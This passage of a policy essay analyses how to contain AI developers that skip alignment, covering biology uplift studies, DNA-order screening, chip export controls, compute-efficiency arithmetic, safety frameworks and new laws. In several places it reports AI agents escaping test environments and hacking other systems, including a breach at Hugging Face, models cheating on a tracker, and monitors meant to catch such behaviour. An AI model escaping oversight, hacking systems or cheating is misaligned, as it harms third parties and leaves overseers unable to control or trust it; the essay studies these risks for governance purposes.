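Current models score well above most specialists on written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models are rapidly overtaking human experts in its tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on practical laboratory questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3, which is now long out of date, scored 43.8 percent on the full set of 322 questions.

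AI also helps beginners on tests of this kind. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people without training biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Results in the laboratory were very different. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and everyone attempted tasks that together resemble the work of a virus laboratory. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made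 success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

So the trial can't rule out either a doubling or a slight handicap. The most natural reading is that in mid-2025 AI could give a beginner knowledge but not hands-on skill. Trained biologists already have that skill, and might gain more from an adviser that knows the specialities they don't. None of these studies measured that gain, which matters because a group like Aum Shinrikyo would recruit trained people if it could. The studies also don't cover the models of late 2026.

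### Screening orders for DNA

One defence is to stop people who know how to make a biological weapon from getting the DNA they need. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening costs little compared with a vaccine factory, and companies can improve it quickly because much of it is software.

In October 2025, a Microsoft team reported in *Science* that it had used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of known dangerous proteins, on the computer only, and that screening programs missed many of them. After the team worked with the programs' makers on a fix, the programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions most likely to remain harmful.

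The coverage of screening is a bigger problem than its accuracy, because even if 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders perfectly, a determined customer will look for the one that doesn't. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. An American framework from the same year applied only to buyers with federal research money, and in May 2025 the White House ordered its replacement. A supplier that considers screening a waste of money is much like a developer that won't pay for alignment.

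### What this implies for *d*

For the cyberattacks of 2026, *d* is clearly tiny, since there have been a great many attacks and companies have recovered from them. But the earlier example required a *d* of no more than about one in 600, and the record isn't enough to establish that defenders would achieve that. If *n* independent attempts have all failed, we can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of success is below about 3/*n*, so showing that *d* is under one in 600 would take about 1,800 failures. Japan's 830 breaches would be too few even if every one had been a serious attempt at catastrophe by the world's most capable AI, and there is no sign that any was.

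Defenders have far fewer attempted attacks to learn from in biology than in computer security, and a single successful biological attack could do much more harm. As Tyre argues, an attacker can choose its field, so good results in computer security don't offset bad ones in biology.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by a little under three and the second by almost six. The NCSC already considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

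Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would also be less reassuring in a fast takeoff, because its last row assumes that attackers and defenders reach that level of effort at the same time. If the system of a developer that won't pay for safety jumped to an effort of 10 while defenders were still at 5, it would have five zero-days, twice the maximum when both sides make equal effort.

The number of known attacks may also be a poor warning of stronger ones. According to Martin, experts had still not seen by 3 November a rise in exploitation that matched the increase in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. Experts took weeks to recognise attacks that were easy to detect, and a more capable system that did nothing noticeable until it was ready might not appear in the figures at all.

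## Keeping non-payers short of computing power

Defenders have an easier job if the developers they fear own few chips. A cult or a careless company that can't train a powerful system, or can run only a few copies of one, is less likely to cause a catastrophe, whatever it thinks about safety. Compute governance, the control of AI development through the chips and data centres it needs, is attractive here because it doesn't depend on persuading non-payers.

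*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or a program for almost nothing and send it abroad, and nobody can take it back. A chip is a physical object, so a supplier can withhold it. Officials can count chips and work out how much computing they can do. Very few companies can make them. When the paper came out, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan made most of the leading AI chips.

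Large training runs are also hard to hide. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do almost 10<sup>15</sup> of these a second, and in practice a training run might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. An electricity company would notice the power use, which with cooling would be around 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

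### From the factory to the training run

Export controls apply when a chip is sold. A government lists the chips it considers sensitive and requires a licence, which it can refuse, to send them to certain countries or customers. But a buyer in a permitted country can resell the chips or smuggle them onwards. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips as one remedy. If every chip had a recorded owner, an inspector could ask the owner to produce it and would find out if it was missing.

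Reporting thresholds apply later, when a developer trains a model. The developer must tell the authorities about any training run that exceeds a set number of operations. A malicious developer will presumably lie, so Sastry and colleagues also consider requiring reports from the cloud companies that rent out chips. A careless developer may well report honestly, since filling in a form takes little effort, and the government then knows which developers to check.

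Cloud companies can also check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks matter because much computing power lies outside the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably still gives less than half, so a regulator that watched only those five would miss most of the world's AI chips. A determined customer might still evade the checks by using a front company, or by splitting a job among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

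The most ambitious tools are built into the chip itself. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a manufacturer could limit how many others each chip can communicate with at high speed. Such chips would still do ordinary work but would be poor at large training runs. A chip could also require regular authorisation over the internet, or block a very large run until several parties had approved it. Other designs would let a chip's owner prove how large a training run was without revealing the data or the code. Some of the tools in the paper are already in pilot schemes, but others need fundamental research, and none of this helps with chips people have already bought.

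Besides keeping a developer weak, chip control can give it a reason to pay for alignment. For example, a government could license large data centres only on condition that their users align their systems. A careless company that wouldn't spend anything on alignment for its own sake might then spend millions to keep its chips. In the terms used earlier, the threat of losing them raises *w*, the maximum tax the company will accept. This won't work on a developer that already has all the chips it needs and doesn't care about the law.

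Restricting computing power works worst against states, because a large country, unlike a cult, can try to build its own chip factory, and cutting it off gives it a reason to try harder. Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of compute governance, along with threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power. The concentration of power is a problem for anyone worried about malicious developers, because whoever decides who gets chips would have considerable power over AI, and a would-be ruler might want that role. To limit such risks, they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, adding legal safeguards and regularly reviewing which technologies need control. They disagree among themselves about which of the tools would be desirable at all.

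### The American rule of November 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. On 19 November 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, made this much harder. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions.

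Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts to use them this way. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

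"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, that many chips would take a year to do 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than ten years to do 10<sup>26</sup>. The rule counts chips in linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one network across several buildings.

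Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay would be real but not huge, since just before each new release, Moonshot's best model would be about six months older than it would otherwise be.

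The same sources said the rule could delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese company, into 2027. Z.AI had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It instead released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is right, Z.AI responded to the chip shortage partly by using its chips more efficiently.

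The rule is some evidence of how chip control works, but it selects companies by where they are headquartered, not by whether they pay for safety. Being Chinese or behind in AI doesn't make a company careless. The rule takes rented chips from a Chinese developer even if it spends heavily on alignment, and lets an American developer keep them even if it spends nothing. When Hugging Face needed a model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, the one that helped was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI.

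### How efficiency wears the control down

Governments can control the supply of chips, but they have much less influence over how many chips a dangerous system needs. Training a program to recognise the images in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons for such falls. Chips do more work per dollar, so the price of a given amount of AI computing halves about every two years. Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes fewer operations.

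Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the leaders as well. Suppose a large company, a smaller one and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and none of them can yet build a system with some dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the large company builds one first, then the smaller company and finally the hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist succeeds, the large company has systems that can do much more.

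Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the algorithms improve. They combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability and compared models' scores with the computing power used in training. Their central estimate was that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall about sixfold each year. If a follower has 1/*R* of the leader's computing power and needs *g* times fewer operations each year, it reaches the leader's present level after

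$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years. For a follower with a thousandth of the leader's computing power, *R* is 1,000 and *g* is 6, which gives about 3.9 years. The 29,000 chips in the earlier calculation would by then have become 29, and a project with 29 chips doesn't need its own power station or even its own building.

The time gained by cutting a follower's computing power grows only with the logarithm of the cut. Halving the follower's computing power adds less than five months, and a tenfold cut adds about 15 months. To gain ten years, a government would have to cut it by a factor of 60 million.

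The sixfold figure is very uncertain. To separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed only in size, and they had three, all made by Meta. The families gave central estimates of four, five and twenty times a year, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. The delay depends heavily on which is right:

| Follower's share of the leader's computing power | Delay at 4× a year | Delay at 6× a year | Delay at 20× a year |
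|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| One hundredth | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| One thousandth | 5.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| One millionth | 10.0 years | 7.7 years | 4.6 years |

A small developer may take longer than this. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test it. But *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements do little for small training runs and a lot for large ones. In its invented example, a new design multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. If a small developer's efficiency improved only threefold a year, the thousandfold gap would take 6.3 years to close instead of 3.9. Leading companies have also stopped publishing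 many of their best methods, so a follower has to rediscover them or hire someone who knows them.

The follower could catch up sooner than the formula implies, because the formula holds its computing power fixed. Even on a fixed budget, it can buy more each year as chips get cheaper. If prices keep halving every two years, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level falls from 3.9 years to 3.2. If it could expand as fast as the leading developers have, it would need about 2.1 years, since Ho and colleagues find that the best models have improved nearly twice as fast as better algorithms alone would explain. In this example, keeping the follower's computing power fixed therefore delays it by a little under two years compared with letting it expand at that pace.

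Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which is useful for understanding the supply chain. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls sixfold every year.

### Leading models below the threshold

Efficient training has already made compute thresholds less reliable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, including some that were among the best in the world at release. A law that applied only above that threshold would miss them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that relying on the threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed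 a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> instead, which McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most because it trains its models efficiently.

At a sixfold improvement each year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress, after which the government has to lower it again. Each reduction covers more developers who are doing nothing dangerous, and the law would eventually cover the small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues want to leave alone. McCandlish thinks regulators should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

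The news also alarmed some people who hope for an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal to let developers share their algorithms openly because inspectors would watch every data centre large enough to use them. If a leading model needs less computing power than the planners assumed, a data centre too small for anyone to watch may be enough, either already or soon. A commenter added that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so an agreed pause couldn't last as long.

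Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought the conclusion depended on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models but may not cover the strongest. Nesov guessed that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that with the better methods of 2026 it would still take about 10<sup>26</sup>, or tens of thousands of H100s running for several months. So the largest projects probably remain visible for now, although the margin is smaller than most people thought.

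Some dangerous systems don't need many chips. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train. A single H100 could do that in three days. Similar programs might help someone design a biological weapon, and no plausible computing threshold would cover them. A government has to rely on other defences against them, such as screening orders for DNA.

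### Borrowing someone else's training

So far this section has assumed that the follower trains its own model from scratch. Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, is much cheaper. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the failed experiments and expensive training that made those answers good. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so the 3.9 years doesn't allow for a follower that distills the leader's model.

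Distillation requires access to the stronger model, which its owner can restrict. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to stop it, and one of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's flagship model. Unlike most things that weaken chip control, distillation can be resisted by a company without waiting for a government, and the company has a commercial reason to do so. But a company that sells a model to millions of people has to let them see its answers. A follower that relies on distillation also tends to stay behind the developer it copies, though perhaps not far behind.

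When a developer releases a model's weights, a non-payer can use them without paying even for distillation. It skips training altogether, so limits on training runs don't affect it. Stealing the weights has the same effect. Pilz and colleagues mention rival companies, states and major terrorist groups as possible spies.

Computing power still matters after a model's release, because each running copy needs some. A cult with ten suitable chips can run a few copies of a large model, while a cloud company can run hundreds of thousands. This difference helps defenders a lot if the attack consists of searching for software flaws or running thousands of scams, since they can search with far more copies, but it helps very little if one copy, given a few weeks, can explain how to make a plague.

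The American rule loosened one control while tightening another. According to Morrison Foerster, it formally repealed most of a January 2025 rule that would have created export controls on the parameters of certain advanced models. The government had already said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule. Parameters are harder to control than chips because anyone who has the parameters can send a copy over the internet. But a non-payer that obtains them needs far fewer chips.

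### How far behind the followers are

The Epoch AI and NCSC estimates mentioned earlier put the best open-weight models four to six months behind the best closed ones. Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind because of restrictions on chips and distillation, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

A four-month lag is surprisingly short. At a sixfold improvement each year, four months is equivalent to only 1.8 times as much computing power, and nine months to 3.8 times. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be 15 months behind. Either the followers train their best models with nearly as much computing power as the leaders, or they get substantial help from distillation and shared methods. The first explanation is easier to believe now that Anthropic has said how little computing power it uses. Test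 scores may also slightly overstate how capable the followers' models are.

These figures compare groups of models, and the developers of those models differ in how much they care about safety, so none of the figures measures how far behind the non-payers are. A careless developer could be at the frontier. There would then be no gap, and keeping that developer short of chips would mean taking away chips it already has. A cult that downloads its models would be at least as far behind as the best open-weight model, and further behind if it could afford only a gaming card. How much protection chip control gives therefore depends on which of these developers is in question.

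### A fixed danger or a moving one

People who argue about compute governance often disagree about what makes a system dangerous. Danger may begin at a fixed level of ability. If a model can design a virus that nobody can stop, it doesn't much matter how good everybody else's models are. If so, controlling chips only delays the danger, because efficiency gains eventually let almost anyone reach that level.

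The other possibility is that danger depends on the gap between the attacker and the defenders. A model that could break into any computer in 2026 may be harmless in 2030 if better models have by then found and fixed the flaws it would use. In this case, the performance effect helps. If everyone's efficiency improves sixfold a year and the non-payer keeps a thousandth of the leaders' computing power, it stays just as far behind. If the leaders also buy more chips while the non-payer can't, it falls further behind. Chip control can keep the risk low for as long as the gap lasts.

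The difference is large in the earlier example of ten developers, with a low tax and one dangerous deployment in five ending in catastrophe. Suppose that chip control either keeps the non-payer harmless for 3.9 years, or lets it deploy systems so far behind everyone else's that only one in 50 succeeds:

| What chip control achieves | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% |
| The non-payer is harmless for 3.9 years, then as dangerous as before | 56% |
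| The non-payer is harmless for 3.9 years, and by then defences stop 49 in 50 of its attempts | 21% |
| No delay, but the gap lets defenders stop 49 in 50 of its attempts throughout | 24% |

These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show that a delay helps much more if people use it. Most of the risk in the last two rows comes from mistakes by the nine developers that do pay for safety, and keeping the tenth short of chips does not reduce that risk.

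Whether defenders are safer with a better model than attackers have probably depends on the field. In computer security the lead seems to matter, because a defender with a better model can find a flaw first. In biology the danger seems to depend less on how far ahead the defender is. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model designed. They expect governments to need a way to restrict the spread of abilities that strongly favour attackers, and to need it early.

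The gap between leaders and followers may also close. Performance on some tasks reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits, and followers then catch up because leaders cannot improve further. Distillation, theft and open-weight releases can close the gap much faster, and caution can too. If careful developers stop for a year to make their systems safe while a non-payer continues, they lose a year of their lead. A pause that covers everyone avoids this, but only if somebody can detect a developer that keeps going, which gets harder as that developer needs fewer chips.

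### Using the time

Pilz and colleagues argue that the important period is between the leaders' discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to people who would misuse it. This period is of no use if the leaders don't know what their models can do. Developers therefore need to test their models thoroughly before release and tell governments what they find, so that someone can prepare before many others have the same ability. The leaders can also use their better models to build defences, and the company that discovers a dangerous ability can decide not to release the model's parameters.

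How much it helps to delay non-payers depends on how long each defence takes to put in place. A four-month lead is useful for patching software, but Britain took much longer than that to approve its first COVID-19 vaccine. Four years would be enough to make every DNA supplier screen its orders and to put air filters in many schools and hospitals, if governments started immediately.

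## Spreading safety norms and making them binding

Norm diffusion is the spread of a safety practice from the developers that start it to others that would never have chosen it. New engineers may bring the practice from their last job, for example, or a regulator may fine a developer that doesn't follow it. Norm diffusion could reduce the number of developers that will not pay for safety, whereas defence and chip control only limit the harm those developers do.

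How well safety norms work depends on why a developer isn't taking safety measures. Developer B holds back because of competition, so it mostly needs to know that its rivals are taking these measures too. A careless developer doesn't believe in the danger, so it needs some other reason to take them.

### How a practice spreads without a law

Safety norms can spread because companies copy each other. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published an equivalent that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a company announcement, Anthropic credits its policy with prompting the other two and with influencing laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic has an interest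 in claiming this influence, and companies with the same worries might have written similar documents anyway, but the order of events is consistent with its account.

Something similar may have happened in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models from inside the company.

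Employees also carry practices from one company to another. Jan Leike, who distinguished the three kinds of alignment tax, helped lead alignment research at OpenAI until May 2024 and then joined Anthropic. But if the employees most concerned about safety leave a careless company for a careful one, the careless company loses the people who would have argued for spending more on safety.

Imitation mainly helps with developers like B, because they can see that their rivals are spending on safety too. It may also influence a careless company that wants to look respectable, but a cult doesn't care about looking respectable.

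Safe defaults are more promising for careless developers. Suppose C downloads an open-weight model that its original developer has already aligned. Removing the alignment would take some effort and perhaps a few hundred dollars, while keeping it would take neither, so C will probably leave it alone. In effect, the alignment tax has become negative. Safe defaults would not stop a cultist, who would willingly pay to remove the alignment. They also help only to the extent that the original model is well aligned, and the open-weight models on Gray Swan's tracker cheated fairly often.

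Customers reward the safety they can see. Insurers have reason to look more closely because they pay when something goes wrong, and they can require precautions as a condition of cover, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. But so far, some seem more inclined to avoid covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so premiums can't reflect its full cost. Insurance may get careless companies to fix everyday failures, but it won't restrain malicious ones because they won't buy it.

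Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that skip a precaution. A careless developer that wants the contract then has to comply, whatever it thinks of the danger, and no bidder is put at a disadvantage because its rivals must comply too. The American framework on DNA screening used public money in a similar way, but suppliers could ignore it when selling to customers without federal funding.

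Liability deters companies by threatening them with lawsuits if they cause harm. It should influence any company with money to lose, including a careless one once it understands the legal risk. But a company can't lose more than it owns. The company in the "dangerous valley" example would bear only 0.2 percent of the harm from a catastrophe. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no courts to hear a lawsuit.

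### Safety frameworks with conditions attached

Safety frameworks like Anthropic's spread quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and by METR's count 12 companies had done so by the end of 2025. Several leading Chinese developers had not. Z.AI had made the promise in Seoul but hadn't yet kept it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework. Whether a company has a framework doesn't prove how careful it is. For example, xAI has one, and its Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs.

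The promises also have conditions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework.

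The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. In the earlier example of ten developers, the tax is low and one in five dangerous deployments ends in catastrophe. If one of the nine careful developers relaxes, so that its yearly chance of a dangerous deployment rises from 1 to 5 percent, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from 11.6 to 12.3 percent. That developer might honestly call this a small change. If all nine relax for the same reason, the risk reaches 17.8 percent.

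Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In two situations, it promises to delay a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

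In one case, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as necessary to show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, has contained the risk. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

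Neither promise applies if even one developer at the frontier is careless, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful rivals. The company could still pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so. The question may arise soon, since Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has.

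Google DeepMind expressed a similar reservation in its 2025 framework. It argued that some precautions do society little good unless all the relevant companies take them, and that whether it adopts them may therefore depend on what others do.

The initial reaction to Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy was "rather negative", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. The analysis notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any of its existing precautions. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter argued that the old policy had clearly been unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change.

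But conditional promises are useful to a developer like B, which would spend far more on alignment if its rivals did the same. If all the large companies made such promises and could check on each other, they might all end up spending more. Checking is the hard part, though outside assessors may help. The weakness is that these promises only require each company to be as careful as the least careful company that counts as a competitor.

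Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any rival's precaution that would greatly reduce risk, provided it costs Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. A cheap technique should therefore spread faster than an expensive one. OpenAI has put a price on one precaution, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports. Its new monitoring checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It takes about 20 percent more computing power, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a rival that skipped the monitoring would gain about

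$$\frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln 6} \approx 0.10 \text{ years},$$

or a little over five weeks. B might well accept a delay like that, especially if it knew that OpenAI already had.

### What the laws require

Laws can bind companies that would never write a safety framework voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue of over 500 million dollars. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to 1 million dollars.

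New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no state had required before.

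The EU's AI Act also covers models trained with less computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

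These laws have already changed what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California and EU requirements. Unlike the company's voluntary framework, it depends on the computing thresholds in the law.

A fine can make even a careless developer pay for alignment if alignment is cheap enough. Suppose C thinks it has a 10% chance of a $1 million fine for skipping alignment. The expected fine is $100,000, so C would rather pay an alignment tax of $20,000. It wouldn't pay $20 million unless the expected fine were 200 times as large. Research that lowers the tax therefore helps with developers like C, as long as someone also threatens them with a penalty. Christiano's two approaches, shrinking the tax and making developers willing to pay it, work better together than alone.

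The American laws don't fine anyone for building an unaligned system, however. California fines a large developer for failing to publish a framework or to follow the one it published, but it leaves most of the content to the company, so a careless company could comply by promising very little. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A company that writes a matching clause into its framework and later uses it is arguably still following the framework.

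The size thresholds spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but a developer's revenue doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. A laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing could escape the heaviest duties. A group that downloads an open-weight model has neither revenue nor a training run, so none of the state laws' main duties apply to it. A malicious developer covered by these laws would lie or move abroad, though it would still have to avoid whistleblowers and auditors.

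### The first tests of enforcement

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, every developer, even one that has never worried about an AI escaping control, will have a reason to supervise its tests more closely. If it loses, careless companies may conclude they can ignore the threat of such suits.

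The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the law has a large gap, because a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it.

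OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers in these two cases, spend heavily on alignment, and their newest models cheated least on Gray Swan's tracker. The authorities know about these incidents largely because the companies or their victims reported them. If regulators mostly punish companies that report their failures, others will learn to report less, and a careless developer that does no monitoring will have no failures to report. A regulator can avoid this by penalising concealed failures much more heavily than reported ones, but it then needs a way to find the concealed ones.

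### An agreed limit on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious norm in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI companies should agree together on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

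Such a limit needs a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. If a test text has *N* pieces and the model gives the *i*th piece the probability $p(x_i)$ after seeing all those before it, the loss *L* and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

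A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely continuations; lower perplexity is better. Companies would promise not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who wasn't sure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, since so much recent progress comes from efficiency. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss doesn't become outdated as training gets more efficient.

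Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. He also raised three objections, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Perplexity doesn't capture what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

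Kaplan also objects that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, he would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

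His additions would make the limit harder to evade, but the results would depend on how well someone ran the tests. A company that is merely competitive might accept the limit if its rivals did too, but a careless one would see only a restriction on its best product and have no reason to sign.

A limit that only careful companies observe can help the companies that don't observe it. If the leaders paused for six months to meet the limit, the developers of the best open-weight models could overtake them, unless those developers depend on distillation. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for national and international standards with common measurements and incident reporting. If enforced by governments, such standards could bind even companies that didn't want to sign a voluntary agreement.

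### How the ozone treaty dealt with holdouts

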